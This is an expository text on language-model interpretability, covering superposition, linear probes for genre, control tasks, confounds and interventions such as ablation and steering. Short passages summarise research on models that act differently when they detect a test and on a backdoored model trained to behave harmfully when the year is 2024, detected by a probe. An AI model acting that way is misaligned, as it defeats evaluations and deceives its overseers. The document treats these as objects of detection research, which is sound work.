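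It is less certain whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real language models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carried over from small networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are perpendicular, so two numbers can hold both without interference. Each number still changes with both features, so the representation is distributed and both numbers are polysemantic, but there is no superposition. Rotating the vectors would give each feature its own number, which no rotation can do for three features in two dimensions.

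### Why the residual stream's numbers have no fixed meaning

The numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret even without superposition, because it is possible to change them all without changing what the model does. In the earlier dot product example, a poem's vector was (3, 1), the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the result was 2.6. Rotating both by a quarter-turn anticlockwise changes the vector to (−1, 3) and the direction to (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product is (−1) × (−0.8) + 3 × 0.6, which is still 2.6. The poem's first number has gone from 3 to −1, but a classifier that uses the dot product will give the poem the same label.

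The same operation works on a whole transformer. An engineer could rotate the starting vectors of all the tokens, then adjust every set of weights that takes input from the residual stream or adds to it. The rescaling between layers does not prevent this. In Llama 3, it divides each number by the root mean square of all the numbers in the vector, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If the rescaling also multiplies individual numbers by fixed amounts, the engineer can first fold those multipliers into the neighbouring weights. The rotated model would produce the same outputs as before, apart from tiny rounding errors.

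A statement such as "the 2,113th number in the residual stream stands for elegy" therefore cannot describe anything essential to how the model works, because it might be true of the original model and false of a rotated copy that labels every text as the original does. Training could still line up a feature with one of the numbers, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. A statement about a direction is safer because the direction rotates with the rest of the model.

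The argument fails for neurons because the threshold acts on each number separately. It leaves (3, 1) unchanged, but it turns the rotated vector (−1, 3) into (0, 3), and rotating that back gives (3, 0) instead of (3, 1). The two networks would compute different things. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. They point out that such a basis makes single neurons worth interpreting but does not guarantee that each one represents a single feature.

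Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The set was about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were the numbers that the feed-forward step adds to the residual stream.

### Why a single weight has no fixed effect

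Individual weights are also hard to interpret on their own. The neuron described earlier, which detects verse about a death, gives death a weight of 1 in every text. A mention of death raises the neuron's output to 0.5 in a poem but leaves it at zero in a prose report, so the weight alone is not enough to predict whether the mention will matter. Cues interact within this single neuron in the same way that made the additive rule fail for elegy and parody.

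Attention can also give the same word a different vector depending on context, as the earlier example of "May" showed. The network's weights stay the same, but it computes new attention shares for every text. To divide an output among individual neurons, Arora and colleagues first fixed the attention shares and the other nonlinear parts at their values for one input. The resulting sum applies only to that input.

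Superposition also creates weights that look meaningful but are not. In the example with three features, the directions for verse and death have a dot product of −0.5, so the effective weight between the two features is also −0.5. This weight is only a side effect of fitting three directions into two dimensions, but a researcher might conclude from it that the network treats verse as evidence against death. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random numbers. The meaningful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

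Ignoring small weights would not solve the problem, because meaningful weights and interference weights overlapped in size when Olah and colleagues used a more realistic task. They describe the work as very preliminary, but suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to reading a model's weights as a general account of its behaviour. If they are right, a researcher who had correctly identified the features for "mourning" and "elegy" would still need experiments to find out whether the weight between them was meaningful or just interference.

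### Novels in activation space

Whole vectors may be better places to look for genre than single neurons or weights. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, tested how much information a vector contains about the book a passage comes from. They cut novels into short excerpts, mostly between 10 and 100 tokens long, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They kept only the vector at each excerpt's last token, which might be a comma or part of a word, and trained classifiers to identify the book from that vector.

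A linear classifier could tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. It did best with longer excerpts and vectors from deeper layers, because in early layers, or with very short excerpts, the vector at the last token did not yet contain enough information about the passage. The pattern was similar in three other small models, from Google, Qwen and Hugging Face, and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tested on a different pair of novels.

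The information was spread out. Accuracy improved as the researchers included more of the directions along which the vectors varied most, and levelled off at about 16. The classifier could combine these into one direction that separated the two books, but that mixture would mean little by itself.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a small neural network to identify 13 books by seven authors from excerpts of 128 tokens. It was right 75% of the time and often confused books by the same author:

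| Author | Books | Confusion with the same author's books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Melville | 2 | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Jane Austen | 3 | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Mark Twain | 2 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Nathaniel Hawthorne | 2 | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Virginia Woolf | 2 | 44.8% | 2.1% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors encode an author's style, but topic or genre could also explain it. Austen's three novels are all about courtship in the English gentry, so a classifier that responded to their subject would confuse them too. The classifier seldom confused Melville's two books, the whaling story *Moby-Dick* and *Pierre*, a dark family drama set on land. If it had been relying mainly on style, it should probably have confused them more often.

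To rule out topic, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six subjects, including guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear classifiers using Llama's vectors could still tell the two models' writing apart. The text was new, so Llama could not have memorised it, and both models wrote about every subject, so the broad topic could not have shown which model wrote a passage. But each model may have used certain character names more often, which would have helped the classifiers.

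Names are a problem for the real novels as well. The researchers divided each book's excerpts between training and testing, so a classifier could learn that "Silas" goes with one book and "Clarissa" with the other, even if Llama had memorised neither novel. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in every excerpt, accuracy was still 97%, so the classifier did not need sentence structure and may have relied largely on vocabulary. A classifier trained to tell Flaubert from Hugo in French was right 79% of the time, and 82% of the time on English translations of the same books. A translation keeps the characters and plot but replaces the author's words, so this result suggests that content mattered at least as much as style.

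A better test would be to train the classifier on one book by each author and test it on another. Without that, the experiments show that a single vector contains enough information to identify a short passage's source, but not how much of that information is about style. They show even less about genre, since the researchers did not label the books by genre. The researchers suggest that their map of the books reflects literary technique, because it places Woolf near James Joyce, a fellow modernist. But the Woolf novels on the map are her first two, *The Voyage Out* and *Night and Day*, which are far more conventional than *Mrs Dalloway*.

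### The sentiment neuron

The best-known counterexample to this is a single unit that researchers could read easily. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels marking them as positive or negative. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and keeps updating one set of numbers, in this case the values of 4,096 units. One unit tracked sentiment so well that a simple cut-off on its value correctly classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

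Radford and colleagues also changed what the model wrote by fixing the unit's value. A positive value produced positive reviews, and a negative value produced mostly negative ones. The unit is about as close to a local representation as anyone could hope to find. It still does not give a simple rule about cues, because a reader cannot work out its value from a review without running the network.

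Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, later showed that although the sentiment neuron was easy to read, information about sentiment was distributed across the network. On the long film reviews, a classifier trained on all the network's units was 92.28% accurate, and one trained without the sentiment neuron was 91.77% accurate. On a set of short film reviews, classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one trained on the sentiment neuron alone. Removing the neuron from a classifier does not change the language model, so these results do not show whether the model could have written convincing reviews without that neuron.

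They also found a weakness in the network's final set of numbers, which Radford and colleagues had used to represent a whole review. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. In reviews about ten times as long, one extra word hardly mattered, but ten had a similar effect. The numbers evidently depended heavily on the last words of the review. A unit that seems to represent a review's sentiment may therefore partly represent the sentiment of its last few words, and a unit that seemed to represent genre would need the same kind of test.

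The training data may explain why sentiment had its own unit. Whether the customer is pleased affects the wording of almost every product review, and Elhage and colleagues found that common, important features were the most likely to get their own dimension. Elegies are rare on the web, so by this reasoning they are unlikely to have their own neuron in a general language model. News reports or computer code would be more likely to have one.

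Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few internal features, because they believed that neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues recently found that neurons could describe the choice of verb form just as compactly, with about 200 of them reproducing Llama's behaviour almost perfectly. But that is a lot of neurons for a choice that depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. A judgement of genre depends on far more, so it would probably take many more neurons, and a person could not apply a list of them as a rule.

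### How well the linear hypothesis holds up

If directions are easier to interpret than neurons, it matters how many properties networks represent as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for and against the idea that they represent properties this way. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, liberal or conservative perspective, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024) reports that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of models. This direction is spread over many neurons, unlike the single sentiment unit in the 2017 network.

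Other properties are not represented as single directions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a single direction would put them at opposite ends. Some represent numbers as a spiral when they do addition. In two models, researchers found linear representations for relations that were common in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version, that some features are approximately directions, has a lot of support.

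Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is too vague to test, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. They propose stating the claim separately for each model, layer, feature and set of texts. Their summary of the evidence includes no genres, so finding directions for sentiment or politics only indirectly supports the idea that there is one for elegy. Even if one layer of one model has such a direction, another model may have none.

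Whether a property seems to have a simple representation can also depend on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62 to 75% of the time, which made the representation look nonlinear. When the researchers asked instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The network had represented the board simply, but not in the terms the researchers first tried. Similarly, a language model might have no single direction for what critics call elegy but still have clear directions for distinctions that cut across critics' categories, such as whether a text addresses a dead person.

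## What a probe can show about genre

The classifiers that distinguished *Silas Marner* from *Mrs Dalloway* were probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. Researchers can also train a probe to predict genre. If a model represents a genre along some direction, a linear probe is the easiest way to look for it, because training searches all directions at once for the one that best fits the labels.

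### How to build a probe

For two genres, the usual probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the linear classifier described earlier, with the cut-off at p = 0.5. For more than two genres, Barez and colleagues give the general form ŷ = g(Wh + b), in which W has one row of weights for each genre and g is the softmax function. Training adjusts only W and b, and the language model's own weights stay fixed. A probe for five genres on vectors of 4,096 numbers has 20,485 numbers to learn.

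The researcher first needs labelled texts, and the labels limit how accurate any probe can be. In *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (2022), Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues released the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which contains nearly 50,000 web documents. Four people labelled each document independently. Their votes often split between narrative and opinion, mostly because the documents had features of both. A probe that must choose one label will get some of these documents wrong, whatever the activations contain.

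Researchers must next choose which activations to use. Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, but it may mostly reflect the last few words, as the final numbers of the 2017 sentiment network did. Averaging all the tokens' vectors avoids this but loses their order. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer. If they try 32 layers and report the best score on the test texts, luck will inflate the result, so they should choose the layer using a different set of texts.

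They then train the probe on one part of the collection and test it on the rest, keeping each author's works in a single part, as Bamman and colleagues did with fiction. Finally, they compare the probe's score with those of controls, such as a word-count model trained on the same texts.

### What a successful probe establishes

Suppose a probe for elegy correctly classifies 95% of held-out poems. The researcher can then say that the label is decodable from these activations on similar data. The claim covers one model, one layer, one choice of tokens and only the kind of contrast in the data. A probe that separates elegies from news reports may be useless for separating elegies from other poems. "Decodable" means that a probe can predict the label, whether or not the model uses the information when it names a genre. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

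A failed probe shows even less. The network may encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use, or the researcher may have had too few examples. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property.

Even a perfect probe would not be a simple rule for genre, because its input is h, the model's hidden activations, which nobody can work out by reading a poem. The probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how faithfully it matches the model's own judgments, because the probe's data don't include the labels the model itself would give.

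### Kinds of text in Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes for genre on the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, using two collections of text. For the first, they wrote 669 prompts meant to produce varied kinds of text and had a version of Mistral-7B answer them. GPT-4 Turbo divided the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each chunk, and people removed the mislabelled ones. For the second, they took texts from CORE and merged its finer categories into eight.

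| Collection | Categories and number of texts | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by Mistral | instructional 1,159; explanatory 699; speech 548; narrative 542; code 290 | 0.98 |
| CORE | news report 6,992; informational 5,917; opinion 4,594; sports report 1,975; personal blog 1,849; persuasion 950; discussion 832; instructional 214 | 0.71 |

The researchers ran every text through the model, recorded the residual stream and the output of each attention and feed-forward step, and averaged the vectors over the tokens. They then trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. Macro F1 averages the categories' F1 scores, so the 214 instructional web texts count as much as the 6,992 news reports. Only about 43 of those instructional texts would have been in the test set, so that category's score is imprecise.

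The probes did better in deeper layers. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that scores were lower on CORE because it has more categories and they are more alike. The generated texts were also easier to classify because Mistral wrote them to order. The 669 prompts produced more than 3,000 chunks, about five per answer. If the researchers split the collection by chunk and not by answer, many test chunks came from the same answers as training chunks, which would also have made the test easier.

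As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. The probes on the trained model did consistently better, which the researchers took to mean that those probes relied on true representations rather than spurious correlations. The control shows that training the language model made the labels easier to decode, but it cannot show that the probes decoded genre.

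The reason is clearest in the starting vectors, before the first layer. If f₁ is the share of a text's tokens that are token 1, and e₁ is the starting vector for that token, then the average over the text is

f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃ + …

with one term for each token in the vocabulary. The average is therefore a set of word counts squeezed into a shorter list of numbers, and a linear probe on it is a kind of word-count model. In the random network, the vectors for "goal" and "penalty" have nothing in common. In a trained network, related words tend to have similar vectors, so a probe that has learned to associate "goal" with sports reports will also respond to "penalty". This would give the trained network a higher score even if it contained nothing about genre except vocabulary.

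### What word counts might have shown

The study did not include a word-count model trained on the same texts, which would have tested this explanation directly. Such a model would probably have done well on the generated collection, where code has its own punctuation and keywords and instructions are full of commands. For CORE, some indirect evidence comes from Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021). In *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification*, they trained linear classifiers on words and grammatical features from 25,178 CORE documents in 26 registers, without using a language model. The 2022 study reports an F1 score of 74.5% for those classifiers and 68% for its own best model, BERT on the full corpus.

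These scores aren't directly comparable with 0.71, because the three experiments used different categories and different selections of documents. But given these scores, we can't safely assume that Mistral's activations gave the probes any information beyond what counts of words and grammatical forms could provide.

Word counts also reflect topic. In an earlier experiment that Laippala and colleagues describe, researchers changed the mix of topics in the test texts, and classifiers that had seemed good at identifying genre did much worse. Models that used mainly grammatical features were more stable but less accurate. A probe could have the same problem. If most of the news reports in a collection are about politics and most of the blogs are about family life, a probe that detects politics will seem to detect news. CORE's "sports report" category even includes the topic in its label.

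### Control tasks and probe capacity

A different worry is that the probe itself does the work. A large enough classifier with enough examples can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, so a high score may say more about the probe than about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then made up a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and using that tag wherever the word occurred. No grammatical knowledge helps with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

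selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random tags nearly as well. Its success on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but it was more selective on the second. It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

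The method needs changing for genre because it relies on words recurring. A probe can memorise a word's tag in training and use it in the test, but whole poems don't recur. If a researcher shuffled the genre labels of 1,000 poems, no probe of any size should do better than chance on new ones, so selectivity would only measure accuracy above chance. A more useful control would give each author a random label and apply it to all of that author's poems. If the same authors appeared in training and testing, a probe that recognises authors would do well on this control, and its low selectivity would expose the problem.

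*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, for example, but has only one tag in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) recommends scoring probes by description length, which reflects both a probe's accuracy and its complexity. These methods can detect a probe that is too powerful but not a confound, because a probe may need very little capacity to pick up something like sad vocabulary.

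Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, used several controls but left a confound. They had Google's Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to academic articles in the role of a British or a Chinese scholar, then trained probes to recover the nationality from the activations. The best probe was 96.8% accurate, compared with 49.9% with shuffled labels and 37.1% for a word-count model trained on the finished texts. But every prompt had named the nationality, and attention can carry information from the prompt to all later positions, so the probe may only have detected a trace of the word "British" or "Chinese".

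The word-count score was also oddly low, below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because each of the 45 prompt templates produced three British and three Chinese texts. When a classifier is tested on a British text, the other five from the same template are three Chinese and two British, so matching by topic slightly favours the wrong answer. A probe for genre would have the first problem if a researcher asked a model to write an elegy and then looked for "elegy" in the activations. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues avoided that problem by running the finished chunks through the model without the prompts.

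### A probe that detected layout

The clearest example of a confounded probe comes from research on how models behave when tested. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the results would be misleading if a model behaved differently whenever its input looked like a test. Several groups have trained linear probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests and taken high accuracy as evidence that models represent the difference. But benchmark questions also differ in format, since many are multiple-choice with lettered options.

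Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its layout. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. For test material without the usual layout, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue. She took the activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. Because benchmark questions were typically longer than requests, she also selected 1,076 requests of matching length.

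The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, where purpose and layout always go together. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of each group that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
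| Benchmark questions | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | test | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | ordinary use | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten requests | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looked almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but it was nearly always wrong on the rewritten requests because it had learned to detect the layout. The results were almost identical at the other layers Devbunova reported, from layer 8 to layer 31. Tone made no difference, since the probe labelled almost none of the requests as tests when DeepSeek rewrote them in an academic tone but kept them free-form.

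Small traces of the rewriting had a large effect on the probe's results. Some of the first rewrites accidentally contained answers, and the probe labelled only 55 to 70% of that version as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it labelled 94 to 95% as tests.

An exam question is a recognisable kind of text, so the standard probe arguably detected a genre, or at least the layout typical of one, when it was supposed to detect a purpose. The second probe used the same kind of activations from the same model. Its success suggests that the information needed to separate the groups correctly was also available to the first probe, but that its training did not require it to use that information.

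The evidence that the second probe learned about purpose is weaker. Each group came from its own source, and the prompts used to test the probe came from those same sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and DeepSeek's rewrites. The opening line of a dialogue is also a doubtful example of a test. When Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, which test how models respond to harmful requests, neither probe labelled any of them as tests. Those prompts resemble what a malicious user might write, so their text may not have revealed their purpose. Still, the result gives no sign that the second probe had learned a general idea of a test. The study also covers only one model.

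### The same test for elegies

A probe can go wrong even when the right information is available. Suppose a model's vector for a poem has two numbers. The first is 3 if the poem contains sad words and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the poem is an elegy and 0 otherwise. A researcher collects conventional elegies, at (3, 1), and cheerful poems of other kinds, at (0, 0). The simplest probe uses the difference between the two groups' averages, (3, 1), as its direction and puts the cut-off halfway between the groups, at a dot product of 5.

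The probe classifies these two groups perfectly. But a sad love poem, at (3, 0), has a dot product of 9, so the probe labels it an elegy. Merwin's one-line elegy, at (0, 1), has a dot product of 1, so the probe does not label it an elegy. The second number identifies every elegy, but the probe gives more weight to the first because the first number differs more between the training groups.

If the researcher adds equal numbers of sad love poems and of elegies without sad words, the elegies average (1.5, 1) and the other poems average (1.5, 0). The difference between the averages is now (0, 1), and with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe labels all four groups correctly. Sad vocabulary no longer affects the label because it is equally common in elegies and in the other poems.

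With real poems, the design would be:

| | Many sad words | Few or no sad words |
|---|---|---|
| **Elegy** | conventional elegies | elegies like Merwin's |
| **Not an elegy** | love laments, mock elegies | other poems |

The researcher would first train a probe on conventional elegies and on other poems with few sad words, then test it on the love laments and the elegies like Merwin's. If it labelled most of the love laments as elegies and rejected most of the elegies like Merwin's, it would be detecting vocabulary. If it got both groups right, sad words could not be the main cue. The researcher would then train on all four groups and test on poets and anthologies that the probe had never seen. Devbunova's experiment lacked this last step, and without it a probe can succeed by recognising the poems' sources.

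Elegies without sad words are rare, so the researcher might have to make some by replacing words such as "grief" and "tomb". Poems in all four groups should be rewritten so that the rewriting isn't a confound. Readers should then label the poems again, since a poem might stop being an elegy once its sad words are gone. The groups also need to match in length, period and verse form. Training a word-count model on the same poems would show whether other vocabulary, such as the names of flowers or "thou", could be enough to identify elegies.

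The design tests one cue at a time. A probe that passes the test for sad words could still be detecting any mention of a death, and separating that from elegy would take another set of four groups. No experiment can rule out every confound, but each makes one simple explanation less likely.

### How the direction depends on the prompts

In the example, the two probes for elegy had quite different directions, (3, 1) and (0, 1). Their cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both directions to a length of one, is 0.32. A cosine of 1 would mean the directions were identical, and 0 would mean they were perpendicular.

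Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found differences of about this size in real models. Noël wrote six introductions that presented a task as a test and six that presented it as ordinary use, then used all 36 pairings with the same task texts. For each pairing, Noël subtracted the average activations for one introduction from those for the other to get a direction that was supposed to represent being tested. When the wording stayed the same and only the half of the tasks used changed, the directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording changed, the average cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More tasks would not have helped, because the method already measured each direction very precisely and the direction itself changed with the wording.

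Changing the wording could even reverse a conclusion. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models scored higher or lower on this measure. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, Noël found that 21 of the 36 wordings gave a positive correlation with size and 15 gave a negative one. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël estimates that comparing models fairly would take about nine wordings instead of the one used in current practice.

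The prompts used to score these directions had the same weakness as Devbunova's standard training data. A word-count model could separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to ordinary use. Noël also built meaningless directions by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test. These reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model. A direction that scores well above chance may therefore be no better than a meaningless one.

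Noël's conclusions are about the method and leave open whether models represent being tested. Probes trained on large and varied collections might also have more stable directions than those built from a single pair of wordings. But anyone probing for genre must also choose a comparison. A direction from elegies minus news reports will include whatever distinguishes verse from prose, while one from elegies minus love poems will not. Anyone who reports a model's "elegy direction" should say what the elegies were compared with and check how much the direction changes with a different comparison.

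### Whether activations contain more than the answers

Probes would be especially useful if they could find knowledge missing from a model's answers. For example, a model might call Goldsmith's "An Elegy on the Death of a Mad Dog" a sincere elegy, even though its activations separated mock elegies from sincere ones. Most research on this has tested factual knowledge, and the evidence is mixed.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a direction from 50 questions with right and wrong answers and used it to choose among candidate answers. On two sets of factual questions, it did up to 32 percentage points better than choosing the model's most probable answer. As a detector of wrong answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the model's probabilities. A better way of using the model's outputs might narrow the gap. A direction built from factual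 questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Two other studies found smaller gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the outputs improved the AUROC for spotting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with baselines that used only features of the prompt, such as its wording and question category. The probe improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise.

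Other results are more favourable to probes. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studied small models that make mistakes when comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear probe recovered the size of such numbers from the models' activations with an error of about 2.3%. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on activations with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates of economic statistics than the language models' written answers, particularly for less common statistics.

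None of these experiments involved genre, but they suggest asking the model for the genre and comparing its answers with the probe's. The researcher should give both the same labelled examples, because a probe trained on CORE learns where the annotators drew the line between opinion and personal blog, while a model given only the category names has to guess. The researcher should also record the activations before asking about genre. Once the model is about to answer, its last activations must contain the answer, because the network computes its output from them, so a probe's success would be unsurprising.

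### Probes as detectors

Probes are still useful despite these problems. The model already computes the activations when it processes a text, so a linear probe adds only one dot product per label, and training it takes very little time. For some purposes, it also doesn't matter why a probe works. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that other researchers had trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. A direction built from simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no, detected the harmful mode with an AUROC above 99%. Building it required no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The result shows that a crude probe can work very well, though this may have been an easy case because the two modes produced very different activations.

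A library could use a probe to find the poems in a million scanned pages. If the probe relied on short lines, it would still find most of the poems, and the librarians might not care that it had learned nothing else about poetry. But it would start to fail if the scanning software removed the line breaks, or if the collection included many tables and lists. The librarians could guard against this by testing the probe on pages from new sources and checking whether line length alone worked just as well. If it did, they would have a simple rule for that collection and would not need the language model.

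## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Librarians who only want to find the poems in a collection can use a probe without asking whether the language model relies on the same information. Anyone who wants to explain the model's own genre labels has to ask. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The information is present, so a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- The model uses the information, so changing it in the activations changes the output.
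- We know what produces the information, so a person can state which cues in a text make the activation high or low.

A successful probe supports only the claim that information about genre is present in the model, while an intervention can support the claim that the model uses it. Writing a simple rule also requires knowing what in the text produces that information, because a reader applying the rule can see only the text.

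In 2021, Elazar and colleagues described amnesic probing, a way to check a probe by intervening. They removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the task.

### Ablation, steering and patching

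The two-number example used for probes can be extended to show how interventions work. The first number in a poem's vector was 3 if the poem contained sad words, and the second was 1 if it was an elegy. Now give the model an output, a score for "elegy" over all other labels:

g = 4h₂ − 2

Here h₂ is the second number. An ordinary elegy, at (3, 1), scores 2 and gets the label, while a sad love poem, at (3, 0), scores −2 and does not. A probe could detect sad words from the first number without error, although the model never uses that number to assign the label.

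Ablation removes part of the activations. To remove a direction v of length one from a vector h, a researcher subtracts however much of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Removing the direction for sad words, (1, 0), from the elegy leaves (0, 1). The score is still 2, so the label doesn't change. Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), and the score falls to −2.

Steering adds a direction instead:

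h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. Adding (0, 1) once to the sad love poem's representation gives (3, 1), and the model now labels the poem an elegy.

Activation patching copies activations from one text into the model's processing of another. If h* is the vector from the other text, patching a single direction gives:

h′ = h + (v · h* − v · h)v

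Copying the second number from Merwin's elegy, at (0, 1), into the love poem gives (3, 1) again. Researchers can also copy the whole vector at one layer and position. Copying has an advantage over steering because a real text determines the size of the change, rather than the researcher's choice of α.

| Intervention | If the output changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depended on something in that direction | The model may not use the direction, or may have the same information elsewhere |
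| Steering | A push in that direction is enough to change the output | The strength, layer or direction may be wrong |
| Patching | A difference between the two texts can affect the output through that place | The difference may take another route |

Each test also needs a control, usually a random direction or a random set of features of the same size, because any large enough change will disturb the output. Even a perfect result doesn't show how the network computed the value being tested. In the toy model, h₂ is 1 for elegies by assumption, and ablating or steering h₂ would not reveal which cues in a poem made it 1.

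### Building a vector for sadness

Sadness is a useful real example because it is so close to elegy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. They had the model itself write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour's fence or a cancelled party, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.

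The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey sadness through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one sad story, the narrator learns that a colleague they trained earns more than they do, leaves dinner uneaten and sits in the garage among boxes that have needed sorting for years.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. They averaged the vectors within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across stories:

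"sad" vector = average for the sad stories − average across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction by Claude. The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of topic as well.

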